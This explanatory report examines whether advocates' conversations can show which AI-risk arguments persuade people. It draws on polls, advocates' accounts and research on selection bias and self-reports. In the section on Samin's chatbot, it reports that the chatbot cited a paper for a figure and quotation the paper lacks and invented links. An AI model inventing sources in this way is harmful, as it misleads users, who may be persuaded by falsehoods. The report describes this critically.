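# Do conversations show which AI risk arguments persuade people?

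## What it means for an argument about AI risk to persuade

An AI risk argument is a set of reasons to believe that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause serious harm, up to human extinction. Researchers, campaigners, company staff and private citizens make such arguments to friends, audiences and lawmakers, but they disagree about which ones to use. Some lead with extinction, while others talk about jobs or cybercrime because they think extinction sounds absurd to most people. Few of them have experiments to go on, so they rely on what has seemed to work. Conversational intuition is a persuader's sense, formed in informal talks, of which arguments work. The question is how far anyone should trust it.

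Take an advocate who has ten minutes with a state legislator next week, time for one or two arguments, and a memory of perhaps forty earlier conversations. The advocate knows how those forty people looked and what they answered, but not what the same people would have thought after a different argument, or after none. The forty may also differ from the legislator, and from everyone who never agreed to talk about AI at all (selection bias). Still, the advocate has to choose, and usually from a short list:

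- AI systems may become more capable than people, and a "second species" cleverer than its makers could push them aside, much as humans have pushed aside other animals.
- Developers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so nobody fully understands why a system acts as it does or can promise what it will do next.
- Criminals, terrorists or governments could misuse capable AI to attack computer networks, build weapons or control populations.
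- Companies and countries are racing one another, and the pressure of the race leads each of them to take risks that it would avoid alone.
- Many of the people who build and study AI warn that it is dangerous, and a layperson has reason to take them seriously.
- AI does harm already, to people's jobs for instance, and the harm will grow as the systems do.

These arguments can lead people to support different policies. Someone who worries only about misuse may want to restrict who gets powerful AI, while someone who accepts the "second species" argument may want nobody to have it.

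Knowing which AI danger people fear most does not show which argument would persuade them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from September, found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents (systems that act on their own) doing so. These figures describe what people feared before hearing an argument. An argument about misuse may have little effect on listeners who already fear it. The argument about autonomous systems meets more doubt, which could mean more room to change minds or more resistance, and a poll of existing fears cannot settle which.

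### A difference between two outcomes

The persuasive effect of a message is the difference it makes to an outcome, compared with what the same people would have said without it. Suppose the outcome is a person's concern about AI on a scale from 0 to 10. Write $Y_i(1)$ for the concern that person $i$ would report after hearing the argument, and $Y_i(0)$ for the concern the same person would report, at the same moment, without having heard it. The effect on that person is

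$$Y_i(1) - Y_i(0).$$

We can observe only one of the two numbers, because a person can't both have heard the argument and not have heard it at the same time. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and even the closest attention to a conversation can't solve it.

Here are four imaginary people, with both numbers filled in as nobody could in real life:

| Person | Concern without the argument | Concern after the argument | Persuasive effect |
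|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Carla | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Dev | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | +1 |

An advocate who talks to all four people sees only the middle column of numbers (3, 5, 8 and 8). Carla and Dev look like equal successes, though the argument moved Dev by three points and Carla not at all. Ana looks like a failure, even though she moved more than Carla did.

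The advocate could ask people where they stood beforehand. That helps, and it would reveal Carla's earlier view, but an earlier answer is only a stand-in for $Y_i(0)$. The person may have read the news in between, or thought harder about AI because somebody asked. They may also give a higher number the second time because they can tell what the questioner hopes to hear, which researchers call a demand effect.

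Random assignment gives up on the individual and recovers the average. A researcher lets chance decide who hears the argument and who goes into a control group, whose members get no message or an irrelevant one. Since chance alone makes the split, the two groups have no systematic difference in age, politics, earlier worry or anything else, including traits the researcher never thought to measure. The control group's average can then stand in for what the other group would have said without the argument. With $E$ for an average over the whole population,

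$$E[Y(1) - Y(0)] = E[Y \mid \text{heard it}] - E[Y \mid \text{control}].$$

The right-hand side contains only things a researcher can observe. (The equation also assumes that the groups don't leak into each other. If Dev repeats the argument to Ben over lunch, Ben is no longer much of a control.)

This can be checked by hand for the four people, since there are only six ways to pick the two who hear the argument. If chance picks Ana and Ben, they average 4 afterwards, the other two average 6.5 without the argument, and the experiment gives an effect of −2.5, even though the argument lowered nobody's concern. The other five splits give −1, +0.5, +1.5, +3 and +4.5. The six results average +1, the true effect. The method is therefore unbiased, but a single tiny experiment can be badly wrong. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many people halve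 it.

An experiment's average result is of limited use to an advocate who is meeting a legislator next week. An average of +1 could mean that everybody moved by one point, or that one person in four moved by four points and the rest did not move. The advocate cannot tell from the experiment how the legislator would respond, and the average describes only the people who took part. Someone who knows the legislator well may know something that no experiment has measured, but that knowledge does not show which argument works best in general.

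### Five outcomes that people confuse

So far this report has used "concern" as shorthand for the outcome of a persuasive argument. When people say an argument "works", they can mean at least five things: the listener finds it compelling, changes a belief, ranks AI higher among political issues, supports a policy, or takes action.

When people say they find an argument compelling, they are rating the argument. Carla might call it the best she has ever heard because she already agreed with it, and such ratings are a poor guide to which messages change people. Ratings can also depend heavily on the messenger. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the research firm Engagious tested an appeal to warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who all run companies that build AI. Liberals found the appeal fairly convincing and conservatives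 did not.

A change of belief is a change in what someone takes to be true, for example in their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Pollsters often ask about "concern" instead, which is a murkier thing. A person can be very concerned about extinction because they think it likely, or because it would be terrible however unlikely. The choice of question makes a large difference to the numbers:

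- Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned.
- The pollster Public First asked 2,064 adults online for Politico, in the same month, how large the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. By the figures in Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% put it at moderate or higher.
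- The magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters in May and June whether human extinction because of AI was likely. Only 27% thought so, as reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

The dates and samples differ, so the gaps are not all due to wording. But a message that changed the first number by five points may not have changed the third at all.

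The gap between what voters believe about AI and what they prioritize is even wider. In the same poll by The Argument, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, while a quarter of the electorate thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high. About 2% did both. The "don't care" in the headline goes too far, since a voter can care about AI and still put prices and health care first. Even so, persuading someone to expect catastrophe doesn't by itself make them vote on the issue.

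People can also support AI policies without believing the danger is serious. Engagious' respondents backed six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, while 73% were concerned about human survival. Public First found the opposite pattern, with 63% seeing at least a moderate risk to humanity and 48% wanting to pause development. Much of this difference is probably because most people expect safety standards to be less disruptive than a pause. Support for either policy is therefore a poor measure of what people believe about the danger.

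Action is the hardest of the five to get. It covers writing to a representative, giving money, attending a meeting or changing careers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks and mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people. He added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Theusch would be very receptive to an advocate's warnings, but more alarm would not obviously get him to act.

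An advocate therefore needs to know which outcome is lacking. If the goal is a law on safety standards, public approval of the idea is already nearly as high as it can get, but people seem to give the issue too little priority and take too little action. An argument chosen because people agree with it may not increase priority or action.

### A high and moving baseline

In the autumn of 2026, an advocate in the United States will meet few people who think AI is going well and needs no watching. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% called slowing AI development a good thing, while 13% called it bad (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on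 their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow development but not stop it. A week later, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults. They found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, and that about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Single polls can mislead because of their wording or because people opt into the sample. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) therefore compares five surveys that all drew their respondents at random. Wording affected the results, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey.

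How these levels have changed depends on the question. The Living Library's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reprints a yearly series from the Pew Research Center, in which the share of Americans "more concerned than excited" about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. Other measures have moved more recently. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. That rise followed two years of improving attitudes. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30% between late 2024 and August 2026. Concern about AI ending humanity has split by ideology. YouGov's *Liberals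 are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026.

A message that tested well in 2023 or 2024 could persuade far fewer people now, even if its argument is just as good. The simplest reason is that the people who were easiest to persuade may already be concerned. When 73% of the public is already concerned about human survival, a message can raise that share only by persuading the remaining quarter or so, who have presumably heard a good deal about AI danger and dismissed it.

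Control groups have also changed, because many people in them have already heard the warnings. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that Lange reported, 69% of respondents had followed coverage of big AI companies asking for slower development. If an experiment on expert warnings had been run that month, most people in the "no message" group would already have heard the message on television. The experiment would therefore have estimated the effect of hearing the warning one more time. Even if that estimate were zero, the warnings might have persuaded millions of people before the study began.

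When concern is already rising, arguments also look more persuasive than they are to anyone without a control group, including every advocate who relies on memory. Concern about extinction among liberals rose by 19 points in three years, so someone who spent those years talking to liberal friends about AI would have seen roughly one in five of them, on balance, become concerned. The advocate may have caused some of that change, but concern also rose among liberals the advocate never spoke to.

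Old advice about which audience needs which argument is probably the most outdated. In late 2024, according to Rutgers University, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. Liberals and conservatives were almost equally concerned about extinction in 2023, but they are now 17 points apart. An average effect across both groups from 2023 therefore can't be used to predict how either group would respond today.

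## What advocates have learned from talking to people

Averages from 2023 may no longer describe today's listeners, so advocates have another reason to rely on their current conversations. Several have published what they said, how people reacted and what they concluded. None ran a randomized experiment, but they noticed things that an experiment could easily miss.

### What one listener can reveal

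J Bostock argues in *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* (2024) that shortening AI risk arguments for the public often makes them harder to follow. ("Yud" is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger from AI.) Bostock admits that this opinion is based on instinct and discussions with people outside the field, not on a rigorous A/B test, in which comparable groups see different versions.

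One of Bostock's examples is a poster that a friend made for Pause AI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. The poster contrasted "narrow" AI, such as a chess program, with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do many different tasks. Bostock's partner called it "very confusing" and took it to mean that an AGI is an AI that makes chess AIs. The poster wasn't exactly false, since an AGI could make a chess program, but it obscured the range of abilities that defines AGI. Bostock drew a new version in which narrow AI does a single bounded task and AGI does a broad range of them.

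Bostock needed only one reader, and no control group, to find this fault, because the question was whether a reader could get the wrong idea. One reader can't show how many others would misread the poster the same way, or whether the corrected version makes anyone more concerned about AI. Bostock is less confident in the rewrites than in the criticisms, which seems right, since the partner's confusion is evidence that the old poster was unclear but only a hint about whether the new one works.

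Bostock's readers disagreed about another rewrite. Katja Grace and Nathan Young had written a short version of the "second species" argument in which an orangutan controls juice with a stick while humans control the orangutan. It then asked whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. Bostock found this bizarre, replaced the orangutan with a chimp, and asked whether chimps are better off because a more intelligent species exists. One reader preferred the original question because humans may now be inventing something that is powerful relative to them. Another expected some people to object that orangutans can't invent humans. A drama teacher who also hosts trivia nights considered about 100 acquaintances and guessed that ten would understand Bostock's examples if given 20 seconds. All of these people relied on intuition about how others would react. Of the two versions, only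 Grace and Young's had been tested in a poll, which Bostock cites.

Bostock also suggests that advocates imagine the listener summarizing the argument back and ask themselves whether that summary would show real understanding. In a conversation, they can ask for the summary and hear which part the listener left out.

Sometimes people understand an argument about AI risk but hold a belief that keeps them from accepting it. Leticia García Martínez briefs British lawmakers for ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recalls a parliamentarian who said that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks, since "That is what boards are for!" (García Martínez, 2025). She asked in reply whether boards always work perfectly.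 More detail about neural networks would not have addressed that belief. Other people assumed that an AI system must be conscious or evil before it can scheme against its developers. She advises advocates never to settle for "That won't happen" and to ask what belief lies behind it. A questionnaire with fixed answers would have revealed the belief about boards only if its writer had already thought of it.

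Conversations may reveal gaps in the advocate's own understanding. Vael Gates interviewed AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI, and *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) lists finding "gaps in my models" among the benefits. Bostock, García Martínez and Gates all used conversation as a diagnostic tool, and it works well for that purpose.

### Fitting the argument to the listener

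In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, Mikhail Samin (2025) describes explaining AI risk to everyone "from Uber drivers to MP staffers". ("X-risk-pilling" is slang for convincing someone that AI threatens human existence.) He can usually tell from people's questions what they are curious about and what information they lack, and he then supplies that information on the spot, in a form they will find intuitive.

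Good tutors adapt their explanations to the listener, and there is little reason to doubt that this helps people understand. But when advocates do the same, it is harder to learn which arguments are best. Suppose an advocate explains the training of AI systems to engineers and talks about misuse to police officers. If the engineers are more impressed, that could be because the argument is better or because engineers are more receptive to arguments about AI risk.

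Samin's most striking result comes from an event for effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement whose supporters want AI to advance faster, so he didn't pick an easy audience. In a funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors back projects, his organisation reports "changing the minds of 3 out of 4 people" there. Even if those four had been a random sample of people at such events, the result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99% (the exact 95% confidence interval). The organisation also doesn't explain in the appeal what counted as a changed mind, or mention checking later whether the change lasted.

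In 2025 Samin built the method into a chatbot that draws on extensive background material about AI safety and prompts people for counterarguments. After a reply, users can answer the question "How helpful was this?" with a rating from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46. Samin's organisation, the AI Safety and Governance Fund, concludes that users on average "moved nearly halfway" to having their minds completely changed.

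Users' ratings of the chatbot can't show whether it persuaded them. The question is about helpfulness, and only the top of the scale mentions a changed mind, so someone who learned something interesting but changed no beliefs could reasonably choose 5. One person chose 0 because they already agreed. Measuring persuasion would also require a record of users' earlier views and a control group, which researchers use in controlled studies of persuasion by chatbots.

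Samin says he worries most about who chooses to leave a rating. People who arrived through advertisements gave the same median rating as everyone else and a noticeably higher average, and his organisation calls this group "more representative" on its AIGSI × AISGF page. The group is probably more representative than AI safety forum readers trying out a new tool, but people who click on an advertisement about human extinction and then rate a chatbot's answer are not typical either.

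More seriously, a reader of Samin's post found that the chatbot had cited a paper for a figure and a quotation that the paper doesn't contain, and that its links were dead. Samin acknowledged that the chatbot invents links, and said that users rarely ask about surveys and mostly discuss the arguments themselves. But a user who believes an invented figure may well give a high rating, so a high rating doesn't rule out that the chatbot persuaded someone with a falsehood.

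His organisation had earlier tested its messages as advertisements on Reddit. By its own figures, 3–5% of the people who saw them clicked, roughly ten times the site's benchmark, and about 75% of votes were upvotes. According to the appeal on Manifund, nobody knew how much these readers changed their minds in the long run, but the clicks do show that a message about extinction can get strangers to read on.

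### Choosing arguments by competition

Another way to find good arguments is to collect many and let experienced people pick the best. In 2022, *$20K in Prizes AI Safety Arguments Competition* asked for paragraphs and one-liners aimed at policymakers, technology executives or machine learning researchers, with the money to be split among roughly 20 to 40 winners. The organisers planned to test arguments on each audience only after the competition, so the judges had to choose winners using their own sense of what would persuade those audiences.

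Judges can tell whether an argument is sound and clearly put, which was much of what the competition needed. *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials* (2022), a later announcement from the organisers, says the competition was mainly intended to compile a collection. But judges of AI risk arguments have usually heard most of them before, and can't easily remember what it was like to hear one for the first time.

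One commenter proposed grading persuasion by trying an argument on a number of people and reporting, on a five-point scale, how much more seriously they take AI risk afterwards. Another suggestion in the discussion was to test whether people could answer questions as somebody worried about AI would, which would measure how well they understood the argument. The two scores could easily differ, because a listener may understand an argument perfectly and still think it is wrong.

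Measuring belief before and after would have been better than asking judges. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used this design at Harvard in March 2026. They gave attendees the same survey before and after a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote, and matched the answers of 89 people. Afterwards the median attendee put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 70% if AI development goes on unimpeded. The earlier answers make it possible to avoid counting people who arrived convinced as converts, but the demand effect remains, and it may be large when people have just spent an evening on a book. The 89 had also chosen to come, so a speaker would probably get a weaker result from an ordinary audience.

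### Ninety-seven AI researchers

Gates chose listeners better. Of the 97 researchers interviewed in February and March 2022, 92 were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, according to the project's *Interviews* page. The other five were recommended. This sample is much better than a memory of talks with friends, though it may still lean towards the curious because people could decline the invitation.

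Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked the researchers what they thought of two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Researchers who disagreed gave reasons that an advocate can prepare to answer, such as that developers would test a system and catch its faults before release.

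Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees two yes-or-no questions, and 82 replied. Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to do something new in their work. The 95% response rate means few people are missing from these results, which is a large advantage over the results from the chatbot's 24 volunteers.

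The meaning of the 51% is less clear. A "lasting effect" could be in either direction, so a researcher who became more sceptical because of the interview could truthfully have answered yes. To answer, people also had to estimate what they would have believed without the interview, which nobody can observe, and some may have said yes to please an interviewer they liked. A control group would have helped, and Gates could have formed one by sending a similar survey to researchers from the same conference lists who had not been interviewed.

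During the interviews, Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about something, and 24 (41%) said they had. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to say yes, and warns that the figure is therefore too high. If none of the 39 people who weren't asked had changed their minds, the share would be 25%.

Gates then looked for what predicted who would be affected. Neither agreement with the two arguments nor a researcher's view of how soon AGI would come predicted a lasting effect or new action at work. None of the people who later did something new in their work had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on AI alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend). The best predictor was whether people said at the time that they had changed their mind, with a rank correlation of 0.49 among 50 people. That may partly reflect a habit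 of saying yes to such questions, but it suggests that an advocate learns more by asking "Did I change your mind about anything?" than by looking for signs of agreement.

Gates also concluded that machine learning researchers prefer more technical, less philosophical texts by other machine learning researchers, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). This preference may make them more likely to finish such a text, but it doesn't show that the text would change their beliefs more than a philosophical one would.

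### Lawmakers who signed

ControlAI has the strongest record of any of these advocates, mostly because it asks lawmakers to do something. García Martínez says that lawmakers and their staff are too polite to tell her "I think this is stupid", so she ignores compliments and counts actions: introductions to colleagues, offers to sponsor events, and above all signatures on a public statement. The statement cites warnings from Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. By May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had signed.

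An American advocate arrived at the same rule. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between Orpheus and hath, describes 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus had in May and June 2023. Orpheus judges the meetings by whether staffers made introductions or shared drafts. By that standard, only about four staffers cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation. Orpheus would emphasize loss of control more next time. That may be good advice, but the meetings provide little evidence for it because Orpheus rarely made loss of control the main point.

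García Martínez avoids opening with "AI poses an extinction risk" because she expects the lawmaker to ask how, and she feels that she lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Instead, she quotes the experts' statement, hands over the list of signatories and watches the lawmaker read the names. Her reasoning is plausible, and she has seen the reaction many times. But to know that quoting the statement gets more signatures, she would have to try the other opening on similar lawmakers, and she understandably doesn't want to waste meetings on an opening she thinks is bad.

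In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez counts 140 introductory briefings and over 100 supporters by February 2026. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author report that the campaign had 125 supporters by May 5, and that about 48.5% of the lawmakers who had not supported it before a meeting did so afterwards.

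García Martínez keeps about 80% of her pitch fixed and experiments with the rest, so a better pitch may explain some of the rise from one in three to almost one in two. But other changes could each have raised the rate even if the argument had stayed the same. She explains that the first signatures were the hardest to get, and that after 40 or 50 of them supporters began to introduce their colleagues. Constituents also wrote more emails, and deepfakes became a political issue. Some lawmakers signed without a briefing, or before it had begun. If the 160 or so meetings were all with people who had not yet signed, a rate of 48.5% gives about 78 signatures, so more than 40 of the 125 need another explanation.

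lgonza and the co-author do make a comparison, with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, for instance, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians for a climate bill, or roughly 45 a year. ControlAI has been much faster. The two writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, as they state themselves, but even a neutral comparison of this kind would mainly be about campaigning. It can't separate the argument from the persistence, the staff or the moment. Lawmakers who were equally willing to meet ControlAI and had not yet done so would be a much better comparison group.

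When ControlAI first showed its statement to staffers and members of Parliament, they agreed that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it, and García Martínez at times believed them. More than 100 lawmakers then signed, so these insiders had badly misjudged their colleagues despite years of experience.

The signatures show that some lawmakers will sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but not that the word helped. A milder statement might have attracted 200 lawmakers, or it might have interested fewer. Advocates still disagree about whether to lead with extinction. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that listeners take the danger seriously when the speaker treats it as obvious and serious, and dismiss it when the speaker seems ashamed. The title of another post, *Extinction risk is not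 the right first sentence*, gives the opposite advice about where to start. Both could be right about the conversations they draw on, particularly if people who open with extinction also tend to be more confident speakers.

García Martínez has learned to ask how many people feedback came from. She now wants far more evidence before changing a message she cares deeply about than before changing a detail. This would protect a message from two or three early critics whether the message is good or bad.

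### The best case for trusting conversation

Advocates who want to persuade lawmakers can fairly reply that nobody can survey lawmakers by the thousand. The United Kingdom has only about 1,700 parliamentarians, including those in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and experiments on the general public may not apply to them. García Martínez expected the parties to differ a good deal, but found that a background in computing or a child who works in technology mattered more than party, which she would not have learned from a poll of voters.

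A lawmaker's signature on a public statement is also a better outcome measure than most experiments have. Lawmakers who sign a statement about extinction may have to defend it to colleagues, journalists and constituents, while a survey respondent can tick "very concerned" without consequence. A signature is evidence of support for a policy more than of belief in the danger, but that support is what matters to somebody who wants a law passed.

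García Martínez compares briefing lawmakers to tennis, which people learn by repetition and not by reading about it. This must be right for much of the job, because she can see attention drift, hear an objection and try another example within a minute. But an advocate gets less feedback than a tennis player on whether a different opening would have worked better, because she sees whether a lawmaker signs but never what the same lawmaker would have done after hearing another one.

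Advocates may also apply lessons outside the setting where they were learned. A volunteer kit by Alon Torres, last updated in April 2026 and made partly with ControlAI's resources, offers do's and don'ts from "140+ congressional briefings". García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings were all in the United Kingdom. If the kit is referring to those, volunteers in Washington are relying on someone else's intuition from UK briefings.

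Small numbers are a problem for intuition as well as for experiments. Suppose ControlAI had let chance decide which of two openings each of 160 lawmakers heard, 80 for each, and that about half of them signed. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the openings would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{80}} \approx 0.155,$$

or about 15 percentage points either way. Two equally good openings would end up at least ten points apart about one time in five. An advocate who remembers the same 160 meetings has no more signatures to go on, and chose who heard what. The advocate does have the questions, the objections and the misunderstandings, which are good material for improving either opening but can't show which of the two wins more signatures.

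## Why conversations can give the wrong ranking of arguments

An advocate who uses conversations to compare two arguments could end up preferring the worse one, because people who stay to talk about AI are not a random sample of the people the advocate wants to persuade. This could happen even if the advocate could see exactly how far each conversation moved the listener from what they would otherwise have thought, which nobody can do.

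### Who stays to talk

Write $\tau$ for an argument's effect on one person, which is the difference $Y(1) - Y(0)$ from before. Let $S$ be 1 for someone who takes part in the conversation and 0 for someone who declines, changes the subject or walks off. The average effect among people who take part then exceeds the population average by

$$E[\tau \mid S=1] - E[\tau] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\tau, S)}{P(S=1)}.$$

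Here $E[\tau]$ is the average effect if everybody heard the argument, and $E[\tau \mid S=1]$ is the average among those who took part, which is all the advocate sees. $P(S=1)$ is the share of people who take part. The covariance, $\operatorname{Cov}(\tau, S)$, is positive if the argument works best on the people who are likeliest to take part, negative if it works worst on them, and zero if effects and taking part are unrelated. (The formula takes two steps to derive. The average among participants is $E[\tau S]/P(S=1)$, and the covariance is $E[\tau S] - E[\tau]P(S=1)$. Divide the covariance by $P(S=1)$ and the result follows.)

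Suppose argument A raises concern by 10 points on some scale among the 30% of people who are receptive to it, but annoys the other 70%, whose concern drops by 2 points. Argument B raises everyone's concern by 3 points. The receptive people are four times as likely as the others to stay and talk.

| | Share of population | Effect of A | Effect of B | Chance of staying to talk | Share of those who talk |
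|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive people | 30% | +10 | +3 | 40% | 63% |
| Everyone else | 70% | −2 | +3 | 10% | 37% |

A's true average is $0.3 \times 10 - 0.7 \times 2 = +1.6$, so B, with an average of 3, is almost twice as good. But only the 19% of the population who stay to talk are observed, and the covariance for A is 0.756, so the average for A among them is higher than its true average by $0.756/0.19 \approx 4.0$. The advocate therefore sees a gain of about 5.6 points from A and 3 from B, and picks A.

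Even if the receptive people were less than four times as likely to stay, A would still rank above B in this example as long as they were more than about 1.7 times as likely. Few advocates would notice a difference of that size.

Statisticians usually study this problem in experiments that rely on volunteers. In *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, Degtiar and Rose (2021) explain that differences between people cause the bias when some people are likelier to take part than others, the effect varies between people, and likelihood of taking part is correlated with the size of the effect. In *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*, Andrews and Oster (2017) discuss a Chinese firm that asked workers to volunteer for an experiment on working from home. Workers who expected to do well at home may have been keener to volunteer. If so, the large productivity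 gains among volunteers would not carry over to the whole staff. Someone who agrees to spend an hour on AI risk may likewise expect to get something out of it.

Random assignment helps a great deal, but a randomized experiment can still mislead if its participants differ from the people it is meant to tell us about. Andrews and Oster cite work by the economist Hunt Allcott on Opower, a company that sent households reports on their energy use. The reports had larger effects at the early experimental sites than at later ones, and adjusting for known differences between the sites did not close the gap. According to a World Bank blog post on that work, evaluations of Opower without random assignment were much more misleading than the first ten experimental sites. Conversations lack random assignment, and the people who take part in them may also differ from the wider public.

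### What listeners report about themselves

Real advocates can't see $\tau$ and have to rely on what listeners tell them. Listeners are often polite, and they can usually tell which answer would please. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) compares a chatbot, an essay and a game as ways to encourage behaviour such as recycling. Afterwards, 79% of the chatbot's users said the behaviour had become more important to them, against 29% of the essay's readers, and no participant in any group reported a decrease. The absence of decreases looks like a demand effect, though the chatbot may also have been more persuasive. People are presumably at least as polite to a person who has just spent an hour with them.

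People can also sincerely praise an argument without being persuaded by it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) tested a chatbot that adapted to people's bodily signals. One participant said, "I actually thought the points it made were quite valid," but reported no change of mind because of a very strong prior opinion. An advocate who remembers only the praise will count this person as persuaded.

Asking people directly whether they changed their minds gives unreliable answers. Graham and Coppock (2021) showed this in *Asking About Attitude Change* by comparing such answers with the results of randomized experiments. In one test, people read about a Republican state legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked whether the accusation made them less likely to support him, 87% of Democrats said yes, while most Republicans said it made no difference. Other people read the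 same description without the accusation. Comparing the two groups showed that the accusation had lowered his support by about two points on a seven-point scale among Republicans and by practically nothing among Democrats, who would not have voted for him anyway.

The Democrats were instead reporting how much they disliked him, which Graham and Coppock call response substitution. Across ten pieces of information and two parties, the self-reports pointed in the opposite direction to the experimental estimate in 12 of 20 comparisons. (The *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* leave that count unchanged.) Similarly, people who were already worried about AI risk may say that an argument made them more worried even if it didn't, so an argument that advocates mostly use on worried people will collect the most testimonials.

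This also weakens the best predictor in Gates's interviews with AI researchers, who reported both the change of mind and its lasting effect themselves.

Graham and Coppock suggest first asking for the person's current opinion, then asking what they would have answered if they did not know the new information. With this wording, the estimate had the wrong sign in 3 of 20 comparisons instead of 12. The guesses were still significantly off in six, so an advocate who asks "How worried are you now, and how worried would you be if we hadn't talked?" gets a better but still unreliable answer.

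People are also unreliable about their reasons. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues secretly altered participants' answers to political questions and presented the altered answers as the participants' own. Participants corrected only half of the alterations. Some also had to explain the answers, and they gave arguments for positions they had never taken. Participants' attitudes shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among people who had invented supporting arguments than among those who had only confirmed the answers.

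A listener who says which argument persuaded them may therefore be making up a plausible explanation without realizing it. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, since people outside a laboratory rarely have to defend someone else's answers. But it does raise the possibility that when advocates ask people what convinced them, answering makes those people more convinced.

There is good evidence that self-reports can rank messages quite well when researchers average them over many people and assign the messages at random. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people talked with AI models under 15 randomly assigned conditions and then reported how much they had learned. Conditions with higher average reports also tended to have larger effects on attitudes, with a correlation of 0.87. The advocate has neither the averages nor the random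 assignment. Even with both, the reports did not predict action. In a second study, they correlated at 0.85 with attitude change but at −0.16 with changes in behaviour, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Memory adds another error. Suppose an argument about extinction has produced five dramatic conversions and an argument about misuse has produced eight quiet ones, out of the same number of conversations. An advocate who remembers every dramatic conversion but only half of the quiet ones will count five against four and rank the extinction argument first, even though it persuaded fewer people. Listeners also misremember. Graham and Coppock cite studies that followed people over time and found that they recalled their old attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. Someone the advocate persuaded may therefore sincerely report having always been worried.

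### The argument and everything around it

How persuasive an argument is can depend heavily on who makes it and in what setting. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults either talked with an AI model or read a 200-word persuasive message it had written. Conversation moved opinions further than the message did, by 41% with one model and 52% with another. An advocate who is good at conversation could get respectable results from a mediocre argument.

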